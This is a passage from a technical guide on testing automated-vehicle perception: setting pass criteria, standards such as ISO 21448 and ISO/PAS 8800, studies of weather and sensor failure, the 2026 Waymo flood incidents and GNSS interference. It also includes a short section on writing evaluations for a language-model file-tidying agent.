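Such figures should come from a judgement about risk. ISO 21448 distinguishes an *acceptance criterion*, which expresses how much risk is tolerable, from a *validation target*, a value used to argue that the criterion has been met. The acceptance criterion might be one accident per so many kilometres, based on traffic statistics. The 990 out of 1,000 is closer to a validation target, and the team has to explain how reaching it supports the claim that the system meets the accident rate.

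The wording of a requirement also affects which failures it allows. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the standards body BSI, works through an example of stop-sign detection. One requirement is that the component correctly detects signs in 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres. If this is an average over all signs, a component could pass while missing every sign in one frame out of 20, which would probably be harmless, or while missing one sign in 20 completely. Counting signs instead of frames would distinguish the two cases.

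Another requirement is that, where there is no sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this would allow the component to report a nonexistent sign in 98% of frames. The requirement was presumably meant to be that it must report no sign in more than 99% of them. A second person can catch such mistakes before testing starts by working out a few passing and failing results from the text.

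Hawkins then combines the requirements into a single score, mean average precision, which reflects missed signs, false detections and errors in position. The score must be at least 0.90. A single score makes models easier to compare, but fewer false detections can offset a rise in misses. For pedestrian detection, the team should keep a separate limit on misses.

### Running the tests

Before training starts, the team sets aside test data. Hawkins uses one set of images for development, another for internal tests and a third, created by people outside the development team, for final verification. For pedestrian detection, the team should also keep recordings from the same place and day in the same set. Neighbouring frames in a video are almost identical, so a detector trained on some of them has been trained on near copies of the others.

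Images of heavy rain may be scarce. In Hawkins's example, too few of the roughly 52,000 images from German roads show it, so the developers add artificial rain with generative AI and check a random sample of the results. This helps with training, but tests on these images are reliable only to the extent that the artificial rain resembles real rain.

The team then runs the tests on the current detector and expects some to fail. If they all pass, the detector may already be good enough, or the tests may be faulty. To check the tests, the team can run them on a detector that always reports an empty road. If that detector passes, the tests are no use.

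Suppose the results for pedestrians detected by the 50-metre point, out of 1,000 in each condition, are as follows. The pass mark is 990.

| Condition | Current detector | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 996 | 995 |
| Day, rain up to 2.5 mm/h | 993 | 994 |
| Day, rain of 2.5–10 mm/h | **962** | 992 |
| Night, dry | 991 | **983** |

The current detector fails in the stronger rain. Retraining it on more rainy pictures fixes that, but the new version fails at night, which the team would have missed if it had rerun only the rain tests. The team can retrain the detector again, exclude night driving from the ODD, or limit the car to 40 km/h at night. At that speed the car needs only 27 metres to stop, so detecting pedestrians at 39 metres leaves the same margin as before. The team should write down this new criterion before rerunning the tests. Thorn and colleagues warn that over-the-air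 software updates can also invalidate earlier results, so the tests need to be repeated after each update.

The team also turns failures on the road into tests. Suppose a car later fails to detect a pedestrian under a black umbrella in 6 mm/h of rain. The team recreates the scene and varies the umbrella, the distance and the rain. If the team retrains the detector on the original recording, it needs new recordings for the test, because the detector may have learned only that scene.

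### Choosing combinations of conditions

Thorn and colleagues describe each test scenario with four elements: the manoeuvre, the ODD conditions, the objects and events to which the car must respond, and any failure that the testers cause. In one of their samples, a car merges into the next lane at low speed on a straight, dry road in daylight, with other vehicles alongside and no failure. A scenario for the rain example might look like this:

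| Element | Value |
|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | Approach a crossing at 50 km/h |
| ODD conditions | City street, dusk, 8 mm/h of rain |
| Object and event | An adult with a dark umbrella steps out from the right |
| Failure | The camera's wiper has stopped |

The framework also includes sample procedures that specify the equipment, starting conditions, measurements and success criteria for each test. A team can run the same scenario in simulation, on a closed track or sometimes on a public road. Testers can closely repeat most conditions on a track, but they cannot necessarily control the weather. The department published the framework as an example, so developers do not have to follow it.

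The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. *Situation coverage* measures how many of the relevant combinations of outside conditions a set of tests includes. Researchers at the University of York developed it for choosing tests, but Shahbeigi and colleagues use it earlier, to write the requirements. Their method has three stages:

1. **List what can degrade the camera's picture.** The researchers start from an existing list of 30 factors, such as a scratched lens, vibration and low light. They give each factor a few possible states. For example, a scratch can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection.
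2. **Combine the states in a grid.** They divide the factors into five groups and remove impossible or contradictory combinations within each group.
3. **Turn each row into a requirement.** One row might have a lightly scratched lens and everything else normal. The detector must then find pedestrians at 50 metres under those conditions.

The five grids have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows, a manageable total of 252, but the researchers combine factors only within each group. A scratched lens and low light are in different groups, so no row includes both, although headlights shining on a scratched lens at night could easily hide a pedestrian. Combining every row of each grid with every row of the others would give about 81 million situations. The researchers leave choosing the most important ones to future work.

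A team would also have to add rain, which is not among the factors in the researchers' table. With four levels of rain, the grid for environmental factors would grow from 12 rows to 48. The researchers exclude factors that only slow the camera or make it drop frames, because these do not change the content of a picture. But a moving car that loses frames may detect a pedestrian too late, so other tests have to cover those factors. The method is a proposal with illustrative expert input, and the researchers did not test whether it finds more failures than a simpler checklist.

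Hawkins suggests finding important combinations with less work by asking specialists what troubles human drivers and earlier automated systems. One of their answers was a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. A team could test the most worrying combinations first and use the grid to look for gaps.

### What the standards require

Four standards cover parts of this process for road vehicles. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Its 2022 edition is still current, but ISO started a study of a working draft of its replacement on 3 July 2026. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to safety-related vehicle systems that use AI. ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, provides a framework for evaluating safety with scenarios. UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) covers the *safety case*, a written argument,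 backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Standard | Hazards and limits | Tests and criteria | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Identify hazards and the conditions that trigger them | Set acceptance criteria, then evaluate known and unknown scenarios | Monitor vehicles in use and resolve problems |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Define the AI system's range of inputs and derive its safety requirements | Give every test case pass/fail criteria | Collect field data, and revalidate after retraining |
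| ISO 34502 | Work out the relevant scenarios on limited-access highways | Evaluate safety against those scenarios | Applies mainly during development |
| UL 4600 | State the ODD and hazards in the safety case | Argue that the chosen tests and criteria are sufficient | Use field data to keep the safety case up to date |

ISO 21448 puts acceptance criteria before testing, as the test-driven approach does. But its clause on improving the design comes before its clause on planning the tests, so it does not require developers to write tests first, as test-driven programming does.

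ISO/PAS 8800 is the most specific about testing learned components. As Hawkins explains, developers must use recognised methods to derive their test cases, including boundary-value testing, which here means testing around the 10 mm/h limit. They must also report any part of the input range in which the component does not meet its requirements. A detector that fails at night can therefore still be useful if the rest of the car accounts for the weakness. The contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft also includes sections on designing thresholds and on retraining and redeploying a model.

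ISO 34502 covers limited-access highways, which do not normally have pedestrian crossings, so the crossing is outside its scope. The standards set out a process for arriving at a rain limit and a pass mark, but the developer chooses the figures, such as 10 mm/h and 990 out of 1,000. These three ISO documents are for road vehicles, though drone makers and developers of software agents can use the same process.

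### How it goes wrong

A team should choose the pass threshold before it sees the results. Suppose the detector finds 962 of 1,000 pedestrians in the stronger rain, and the team then decides that 960 is enough. The detector now passes, but the car is no safer. Sometimes a team has a good reason to change a criterion, such as a new measurement of braking distance. It should record the reason and have somebody outside the development team approve the change. It should also ask whether it would have made the same change if the detector had found 995 of the pedestrians.

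O'Malley (2023), in *A Scenario-Based Test Selection and Scoring Methodology*, warns that a car whose developer knows the test scenarios in advance can score very highly without being as safe as the score suggests. Repeatedly adjusting a car to pass the same test has a similar effect, even without cheating. O'Malley proposes two sets of scenarios. A fixed set allows comparisons between vehicles with the same operational design domain and abilities, while a partly random set prevents developers from preparing for particular scenarios. If a car does much better on the fixed set than on a random set of similar difficulty, its developer may have tuned it to the test.

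Thorn and colleagues say that an automated vehicle should be able to identify whether it is inside its ODD, so the limits need to be ones the car can measure. A limit of 10 mm/h of rain is easy to apply in a laboratory with a rain gauge, but the nearest gauge to a car may be several kilometres away, and the sensor that controls the wipers may not give a reliable rate. Hawkins's fog test has a similar weakness. The chosen model met its target up to 0.5 on a scale of artificial haze, but a driver or car cannot readily convert that into metres of visibility. One solution is to base the limit on something the car can observe. For example, it could record the distance at which its camera recognises road signs on its map, and slow down when that distance shrinks. The team would first have to show that this distance also predicts how well the car detects pedestrians.

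An operational design domain (ODD) described only in human categories can miss conditions that affect the model. People divide weather into rain, fog and snow, but a neural network receives arrays of numbers and may be sensitive to other differences. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, by Ryan and McDermid, shows an image detector that labelled street art on a building as a bus. An ordinary list of weather and road types would not lead a tester to try that picture. Ryan and McDermid argue that relying too much on a human description creates false confidence, and that conditions that are hard for people are not necessarily hard for the model.

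They propose studying the model to find its actual limits, then designing protection around the gaps, though they say they are unsure how feasible this is. The team can do a modest version now by collecting all the missed pedestrians, whatever the weather, and looking for what they have in common. If most of them wore coats about as bright as the road behind them, the team should add contrast to its list of variables. Rain would still belong on the list, since it lowers contrast and lengthens braking distances, but tests at 10 mm/h with people in yellow jackets would not be enough.

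### Writing evaluations before a language-model feature

Developers of language-model products can work in a similar way by writing an evaluation before they build a feature. An evaluation is a set of tasks with a method for scoring the results. Suppose a team wants its folder-tidying agent to delete duplicate files. The main hazard is that the agent deletes the only copy of a file.

The team first sets limits that it can check, such as folders with up to 2,000 files, certain file types and a fixed list of tools. "Simple folders" would be too vague. It then prepares 50 test folders, some with exact copies and others with files that have the same name but different contents. The agent passes if it removes at least 90% of the duplicates and never deletes the last copy of any file. An ordinary program can check both by comparing the folder before and after. The team uses the pass^k measure and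 requires the agent to succeed in all five runs on each folder. An agent with a 95% chance of handling a folder correctly would succeed in all five runs only about 77% of the time, if the runs were independent.

Before the team adds the feature, the agent deletes nothing, so it fails the test for removing duplicates, as it should, but passes the test for keeping files. To check that the second test works, the team can run it on a deliberately bad program that treats any two files with the same name as duplicates, and confirm that the program fails.

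The team sets some folders aside while it writes the agent's instructions, and tests the agent on all 50 again whenever the model, the instructions or a tool changes. If a user loses a file, the team adds a similar folder to the set, without the user's private data. The team should avoid publishing the test folders, because a later model could train on them.

Some requirements are harder to score. A program can check whether a file still exists, but not whether the agent explained clearly what it had deleted. Teams often use a second language model to grade these answers. They should first compare its grades with human grades on a sample that includes bad answers, because a lenient grader would make every later version look safe.

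## Testing in rain, fog, snow and floods

The 10 mm/h rain limit in the robotaxi example was provisional, because nobody had yet measured where detection starts to fail. To find that point, testers need bad weather that gets worse in known steps. They also have to test what the car does after it detects a hazard.

### What weather does to the sensors

A camera depends on contrast between an object and its background. Fog reduces that contrast because its droplets scatter light from the object away from the lens and scatter daylight into the lens. Raindrops on the lens blur the picture, snow hides lane markings, and a low sun can overexpose the image.

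A simple formula gives a rough idea of the effect of fog:

share of contrast left = e^(−3 × distance ÷ visibility)

Visibility here is the distance at which about 5% of the contrast is left. Lidar measures the reflection of its own light, which passes through the fog twice, so the 3 in the formula becomes a 6. The results below are for a pedestrian 50 metres away.

| Visibility | Contrast left for the camera | Lidar echo compared with clear air |
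|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 74% | 55% |
| 150 m | 37% | 14% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.2% |

The lidar figures are approximate because they assume that fog scatters infrared light as much as visible light. Lidar can work with weak echoes, but fog and rain also produce false echoes from droplets close to the car. Heavy rain can prevent lidar from detecting objects, according to *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026).

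Radar works better in fog than other sensors do. Its radio waves are about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so they pass through with little loss. Heavy rain weakens them somewhat, and slush can cover the sensor. Radar also gives a coarse picture. It can detect a van in fog, but it cannot read a stop sign and may not distinguish a pedestrian from a parked car beside them.

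Combining several sensors, known as *sensor fusion*, helps most when they fail at different times. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 2% of pedestrians in clear weather and 40% in dense fog, and 5% of driving is in dense fog. Each sensor then misses 3.9% overall. If the misses were unrelated, both sensors would miss the same pedestrian about 0.15% of the time. But most joint misses happen in fog, where both miss 16% of pedestrians (0.4 × 0.4), so the overall rate is about 0.84%, more than five times the first estimate. A team should measure joint misses separately for each kind of weather instead of multiplying the sensors' average miss rates.

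Sensor fusion can still work well in bad weather. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Pettersen and Zhu, 2026) cites a system with several types of sensor that kept its performance in bad weather absent from its training data.

Tesla's driving software relies on cameras alone, so no other type of sensor can compensate when the picture is poor. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into how the software performs in reduced visibility, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tests of camera-only cars need to check whether the software detects the loss of visibility and responds in time.

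### Ways to produce bad weather

Testers can alter ordinary photographs, use a driving simulator, spray water and fog in a weather chamber, or wait for real storms. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Method | Cost | Control | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | Very low | Exact and repeatable | Low to moderate, and usually for cameras only |
| Simulator | Low once it is set up | Exact, including the car's speed and position | Moderate, with simplified weather |
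| Weather chamber | High | Good, with measured amounts of water or fog | High for the sensors, but over short distances and at low speeds |
| Real storms | High, with long waits | Almost none | Complete, but the worst conditions are rare |

Tests on altered images can be very large because they take little computing time. Pettersen and Zhu's main experiments involved 57,400 altered images and took less than 11 hours on a desktop computer. A team waiting to record real scenes of a pedestrian at a crossing at dusk in 25 mm/h of rain might collect a handful of examples in a year.

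There is little direct evidence on whether results on altered images predict results in real weather. Pettersen and Zhu cite some research suggesting that training on artificial fog can prepare a model for real fog, and other research in which artificial weather gave little benefit or worsened results on clear images. These findings are mostly about training, and an image can be good enough for training a model but not for measuring its limits. Neither of the February 2026 studies described below compares its results with real rain, fog or snow.

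A team can compare real and artificial rain on a small scale. It could park a car at a crossing and record pedestrians on a dry day and again in 5 mm/h of rain, then add artificial rain to the dry recordings. If several detectors rank in the same order on the real and artificial rain, the altered images are useful for choosing between them. To set a rainfall limit in millimetres per hour, the team also needs each detector's miss rate to be similar on both.

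### How strong the weather gets before a detector fails

Many benchmarks alter test images at a few fixed strengths. They measure how often a detector fails at each strength, but not the exact strength at which it starts to fail. Pettersen and Zhu searched for that point in four detectors.

The researchers used 100 photographs, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO, a public collection of everyday pictures. A software tool added fog, rain, snow, shadow or sun flare, or made the picture brighter or darker. The strength of each alteration rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5%. At each step, the researchers compared the detector's output with its output for the original photograph. They counted a failure if the detector reported a different type of object or if the box it drew around the object no longer overlapped the original box closely enough.

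The *first failure coefficient* for a photograph is the lowest strength that causes a failure. A detector's score is its average coefficient over all 100 photographs, and higher is better. For example, a detector that first fails at 30%, 50% and 70% on three photographs has an average of 50% over those three.

| Alteration | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70.0% | 61.1% | 59.0% | 54.2% |
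| Rain | 62.1% | 40.2% | 39.4% | 40.4% |
| Snow | 36.5% | 15.1% | 19.3% | 12.5% |
| Shadow | 51.2% | 19.5% | 20.2% | 10.4% |
| Sun flare | 84.4% | 52.7% | 50.4% | 54.5% |
| Brighter | 100.0% | 25.0% | 24.0% | 16.5% |
| Darker | 98.8% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| **Average** | **71.9%** | **43.5%** | **43.0%** | **39.6%** |

Faster R-CNN scored highest in every condition. It first proposes regions that may contain objects and then examines them, which takes longer than a YOLO detector's single pass. The score doesn't include this delay, although a moving car travels farther before a slower detector returns a result. YOLOv11s scored only half a point more than the older YOLOv5s overall, and did worse in snow and shadow.

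The averages are too high to use as operating limits. The paper concludes that relying on Faster R-CNN could be dangerous in fog above 70%, but scores varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 18.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, Faster R-CNN has already failed on about half of the photographs at 70% fog, and on one in six at 52%. Keeping failures to 5% of photographs would require a limit of about 40%. The paper also suggests taking the standard deviation into account when setting a threshold.

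The scoring can also hide dangerous misses. It compares each of the detector's outputs with its own output in clear conditions, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in the original photograph is not penalised for missing them again in fog. The researchers counted only the best-recognised object in each picture, so a detector could miss a pedestrian and still pass because it found a nearby bus. People would need to label the pedestrians before a team could use this method to set a limit for a crossing.

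Some of the failures probably came from the tool that drew the weather. In fog, the detectors' confidence fell gradually. In rain, it dropped suddenly at strengths of about 40% and 60%, and in snow it dropped as the strength rose from 0 to 2.5%, then partly recovered. All four detectors showed these sudden drops, so the researchers attribute them to the tool. The average rain scores, 39–40% for three detectors and 62% for Faster R-CNN, are also close to the strengths where confidence dropped, so the table may partly measure how the tool draws rain.

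The strengths have no physical unit either, so rain at 40% might look like 5 mm/h or 50 mm/h. Pettersen and Zhu say testers must match the rain scale to millimetres per hour, and the fog scale to visibility, before the thresholds are useful in practice.

A second experiment tested whether training on artificial weather helps. The detectors came from a university racing team, whose driverless car has to find the cones beside a track. The original version scored 83.9% on average over the seven alterations. After training on artificial weather and extra pictures of orange cones, it scored 89.6%. Versions with more training scored slightly lower.

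Retraining raised the score for sun flare from 65% to 92.5%, but improved the scores for rain and darkness by only 2 to 5 points. The score for snow fell from 72.4% to 69.7% at best. The tests used the same kinds of artificial weather as the training, so the gains might be smaller in real weather.

### Detecting a stop sign in time

A detector in a moving car has to find an object early enough for the car to stop. Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. A simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h), and five detectors processed the images from its camera.

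The researchers averaged the detectors' confidence that there was a stop sign, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car was within its stopping distance, and then stay at or above that level. They calculated the stopping distance with this formula:

stopping distance = (speed × reaction time ÷ 3.6) + speed² ÷ (250 × friction)

With a reaction time of one second, a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.75, and about 51 metres on wet asphalt with a coefficient of 0.25.

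All the tests used a dry-road stopping distance of 25.55 metres, even in heavy rain. A detector that became confident at 30 metres would therefore pass in the rain, although the car could not stop in time. A friction value of 0.25 is pessimistic for a road that is merely wet, but a car braking at 4 m/s², as in the crossing example, would still need about 36 metres. A team repeating the experiment should calculate the stopping distance for each road surface.

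The first set of tests had 972 scenarios. It combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction, from a clear view to a sign that was hard to pick out (3⁵ × 4 = 972). The second set had 1,056 scenarios with more severe weather and more obstructions, including trees, graffiti and altered signs.

Fog and a low sun had the largest effects among the weather settings. In clear weather with no obstruction, average confidence passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance. The table compares this result with some of the paper's difficult cases.

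| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, full view of the sign | Above 0.75 | Well before 25.55 m |
| Clear weather, ambulance hiding part of the sign | About 0 | Below 13.6 m |
| Heavy rain at night, same ambulance | Close to 0 | About 12.6 m |
| Heavy rain by day, same ambulance | About 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Cloud, rain and fog at night, same ambulance | Close to 0 | 11–12 m |
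| Extreme rain, fog and a low sun, tree hiding part of the sign | About 0.70 | Briefly at 19.6 m, then steadily from about 8 m |

In the four cases where an ambulance blocked the sign, the ambulance caused most of the delay in detection. Even in clear weather, the sign was not detected until it was less than 14 metres away, and bad weather reduced that distance by only another metre or two. The effect of weather is easier to see when nothing blocks the sign. In that case, the confidence of YOLOv8, one of the five detectors, fell as the simulated fog increased from 0 to 67%.

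The software's confidence in detecting the sign sometimes fell as the car got closer. In the rain at night, it reached 0.68 at 16.6 metres, fell to 0.55 at 13.6 metres and then rose again. A car might start to brake and then release the brakes because its software no longer detects the sign. A test on separate photographs would not expose this, so testers need to examine the car's whole approach to the sign.

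The researchers also measured how much the five detectors disagreed. Wide disagreement often accompanied poor detection, so it could be a useful warning. But sometimes the detectors agreed because all five had missed a sign. All five had trained on the same photo collection, COCO, which may have made shared mistakes more likely.

The researchers made two runs with a real car, using its camera but not its lidar or radar, while a person stood in front of part of the sign. At 10 mph (16 km/h), average confidence fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the sign was 10 metres away, then recovered just before the 6-metre stopping distance. At 25 mph (40 km/h), confidence was about zero at the 19-metre stopping distance and did not reach 0.75 until the car was about 13 metres away. These runs support the finding that an obstruction can delay detection or make it unstable. They do not test whether the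 simulated weather is accurate, because the paper reports no bad weather during either run.

The paper details eight difficult simulated cases that show what can go wrong, but it does not report what share of all 2,028 scenarios failed. Vassilev and colleagues note that CARLA's weather is simplified and that its images lack the motion blur a real camera produces at speed. Testing every combination limited how many conditions they could include, so they suggest sampling at random or concentrating the search around difficult cases.

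The two studies reached different results about darkness. The four detectors in the photograph study kept working until the pictures were almost black, while a low sun was one of the most harmful conditions in the simulator. The comparison is not exact because the studies used different detectors and objects. But darkening a daytime photograph mainly lowers its brightness, while a simulated night also changes the light and shadows. A team that tested only darkened photographs could wrongly conclude that its car was ready to drive at night.

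### Setting a rain limit

Suppose a team has measured *recall*, the share of pedestrians that a detector finds, in real rain. Recall is 0.95 at 10 mm/h and 0.88 at 25 mm/h, and the team requires at least 0.93. These figures are for single pictures, so they can be lower than the 99% required earlier for finding a pedestrian at some time before the 50-metre point.

If recall falls in a straight line between the two measurements, it drops by 0.07 over 15 mm/h. The team can spare a drop of 0.02:

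10 + 15 × (0.95 − 0.93) ÷ (0.95 − 0.88) ≈ 14.3 mm/h

This is only the best estimate, because each measurement comes from a limited number of pictures. If the team used 1,000 separate pedestrians at each rain rate, a cautious lower estimate of recall would be 0.939 at 10 mm/h and 0.863 at 25 mm/h. The true recall would exceed an estimate made this way in about 95% of such tests. Repeating the calculation with these lower figures gives about 11.7 mm/h, so the team might write a limit of 11 mm/h into the ODD.

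With only 200 pedestrians at each rainfall rate, the lower estimate at 10 mm/h would be about 0.925. The team would have too little evidence even for a limit of 10 mm/h, although the measured recall would still be 0.95. It could record more pedestrians or choose a lower limit, but extra frames of the same people would not help.

The straight line is also an assumption. Recall might stay at 0.95 up to 11 mm/h and then drop suddenly as water covers the lens, so the team should test just below and just above the proposed limit, such as at 10, 11, 12 and 14 mm/h. It should also repeat the calculation for dusk and night, since a limit based on daytime rain could be too high after dark. If the car's rain measurement can be 2 mm/h too low, the car should apply the limit when it measures 9 mm/h.

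### From detecting water to staying out of it

A flood is harder to test than rain because the car also has to judge whether it can cross. Smooth water can reflect lidar light away from the car, and a camera may see mostly reflected sky. A puddle 5 cm deep can look much like one 50 cm deep. A car may also detect water that might be impassable and still not stop, as happened in Waymo's April incident.

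That car was in San Antonio, Texas. The water swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026), but nobody was hurt. The section on the cause is blank in Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, so the report does not explain why the car continued. The planning software may have estimated that the water was shallow enough to drive through, or it may have reacted too late.

A faster car has to react earlier. With the formula and wet-road friction from the NIST study, a car needs about 37 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 84 metres from 40 mph. A car that detects deep water 60 metres ahead could therefore stop in time from 25 mph but not from 40 mph. The recall concerned faster roads, so a flood test should include them.

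The restrictions that Waymo placed on all 3,791 cars that day were an interim remedy. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. Waymo also said it was limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

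These measures did not prevent another incident. On 20 May, an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck, according to TTNews's *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (San Mateo Daily Journal, 2026) reported that at least one other Waymo had trouble in the same storm. Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and had already paused it in San Antonio. It was also working on its software for detecting flooded roads, according to *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026). Restrictions based on weather and maps only help if the company correctly predicts where and when a flood will occur, so cars still need to be able to stop for floods that nobody predicted.

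In San Francisco on 18 November 2026, Waymo's cars stopped for water, but several caused traffic jams on flooded streets, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) in The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents. One car was blocking Oak Street at about 10:20 a.m., and Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) attributes the pause to heavy rain and local flooding.

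Signs of trouble may have appeared earlier. Barmann reports that the rider whose car pulled over about ten times posted a video at around 10:20, after an hour and a half in the car, so the trip must have started before 9 a.m. A company could pause the service when cars repeatedly stop for water, for example if five cars stop within ten minutes.

A flood test therefore needs a pass criterion for each step, from detecting the water to pausing the fleet. The figures below are illustrative.

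| Step | Example of a pass criterion | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the water | Report it at least 90 metres ahead on a 40 mph road | The San Antonio car detected it, but the distance is not public |
| Judge whether to cross | Treat water of unknown depth as impassable | The San Antonio car identified the water as possibly impassable |
| Stop or turn away | Never enter deep water in 100 runs | The San Antonio and Atlanta cars drove in |
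| Keep the road clear | Leave the traffic lane within two minutes | A car blocked a lane on Oak Street |
| Pause the fleet | Accept no new trips after five water stops in ten minutes | Waymo paused about 40 minutes after the Oak Street report |

Testers can run the first three steps on a closed track with a shallow basin, stopping the car before it reaches a dangerous depth. They should include harmless puddles, because a car that refuses to cross any water would block roads every time it rained. Simulation is safer for fast-moving floods, but the simulated sensors need to reproduce reflections and missing lidar echoes.

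A company can also stop service before bad weather arrives. Waymo paused service in the San Francisco Bay Area on 23 November because of the forecasts and announced the pause a day ahead, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). It had also paused there earlier because of a flash flood warning, as KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported.

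A team can test such a rule on past storms by applying it to each morning's forecasts and comparing the result with records of which streets flooded later. The team would count the cars still on the road near a flood and the days when the service paused but no flood came. It should use only information available at the time, because a rule that uses the final rainfall figures would look much better than it could be in practice.

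## Testing the loss of GPS and other sensors

Sensors on a car or drone can fail even in good weather. A jammer can block GPS, a connector can work loose, and a knock in a car park can turn a lidar by one degree. Testers can cause and repeat most of these faults at will, which they cannot do with a storm. The hardest faults to test are those in which a sensor keeps sending plausible but wrong readings.

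### How a vehicle estimates its position

GPS is one of several global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). A receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites, then calculates its position and the exact time. Under an open sky, an ordinary receiver is accurate to a few metres, and its error does not grow during a trip.

An *inertial measurement unit* contains accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure acceleration and rotation. Software adds up the accelerations to get speed, and the speeds to get distance. *Odometry* measures movement from the turning of the wheels or from how the scene shifts between camera pictures. *Map matching* compares what the sensors detect with a stored map or satellite image.

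A program called a Kalman filter usually combines these sources. It predicts the vehicle's position from its last position and its motion, compares the prediction with each new reading, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. The more accurate a reading is assumed to be, the further the estimate moves.

| Source | Main weakness | Learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Weak signals that are easy to block or imitate | No |
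| Inertial sensors | Small errors build up quickly | Usually not |
| Wheels | Slipping, or a worn tyre that changes the distance per turn | No |
| Camera motion | Darkness and featureless ground | Increasingly |
| Map matching | Out-of-date maps and places that look alike | Often |

Machine learning is used mainly to match one picture with another. Hand-written methods did most of this matching for a long time, but learned methods have begun to outperform them on standard benchmarks, according to *Evaluation of Image Matching Methods for Visual Odometry on UAVs* (2026). The filter is usually hand-written, so testers can check its thresholds with boundary values, but testing the learned matcher requires a large and varied set of pictures.

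### Lost, coarse, late or false

| Fault | Example | What can reveal it | How to inject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | A jammer or a tunnel | Readings stop | Disconnect the antenna |
| Coarse | Signals bouncing off tall buildings | Readings scatter widely | Add random errors |
| Late | A reading from half a second ago | Its timestamp | Hold each reading back |
| Plausible but false | A spoofer imitating the satellites | Disagreement with another sensor | Add an offset that grows slowly |

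If a car is travelling at 15 m/s, a GPS reading that arrives half a second late places it 7.5 metres behind its true position, even if the reading was accurate when the receiver took it.

Random errors are easy to inject, but a system can pass a test that uses them and still follow a false position. *S-RAF* (2024), a framework for testing simulated driving agents, adds random errors to the satellite, inertial and speed readings. A filter can average out much of this noise, because the average of 100 independent readings has about a tenth of the error of a single one. But no amount of averaging reduces a constant offset of 20 metres.

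False positions are the hardest to test because no part of the system reports an error. Pilots usually notice jamming at once, but spoofing can produce a false position without setting off a cockpit warning, according to the *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) by IATA, the airlines' trade association.

A filter that rejects any GPS reading more than 10 metres from its prediction will reject a false signal that jumps 50 metres at once. But a spoofer can start the false position at the true one and move it away at 0.5 m/s. Each reading is then close to the prediction, so the filter accepts it, and after two minutes the estimate is 60 metres off.

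### How often aircraft lose GPS

The best figures come from airliners, which record the loss of GPS automatically. The table combines IATA's rates with counts from Latvia's state air traffic company, reported in Nozare.lv's *GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā desmit mēnešos samazinājies par 27,7%* (2026).

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights worldwide | Disruptions in Latvian airspace |
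|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 | – |
| 2022 | 30.9 | 26 |
| 2023 | 39.9 | 342 |
| 2024 | 56.1 | 820 |
| 2025 | 57.1 (provisional) | 1,276 |
| 2026, January–October | – | 848 |

The Latvian count for 2026 is 27.7% lower than for the same months of 2025, but interference remained frequent elsewhere on the Baltic. Poland's telecommunications institute recorded major disruption along the north coast on 63% of days in August (Parsonson, 2026, *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country’s North Coast*). In November, interference forced a Finnair flight to break off its approach to Kuopio in Finland, though it landed on time after changing runway and direction (Katola, 2026, *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*).

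Most reported interference is jamming, but spoofing is growing faster. IATA's *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (2025) counted 25,756 reports of jamming and 10,497 of spoofing between January 2023 and September 2024. According to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*, jamming has increased by 67% since 2023 and spoofing by 193%.

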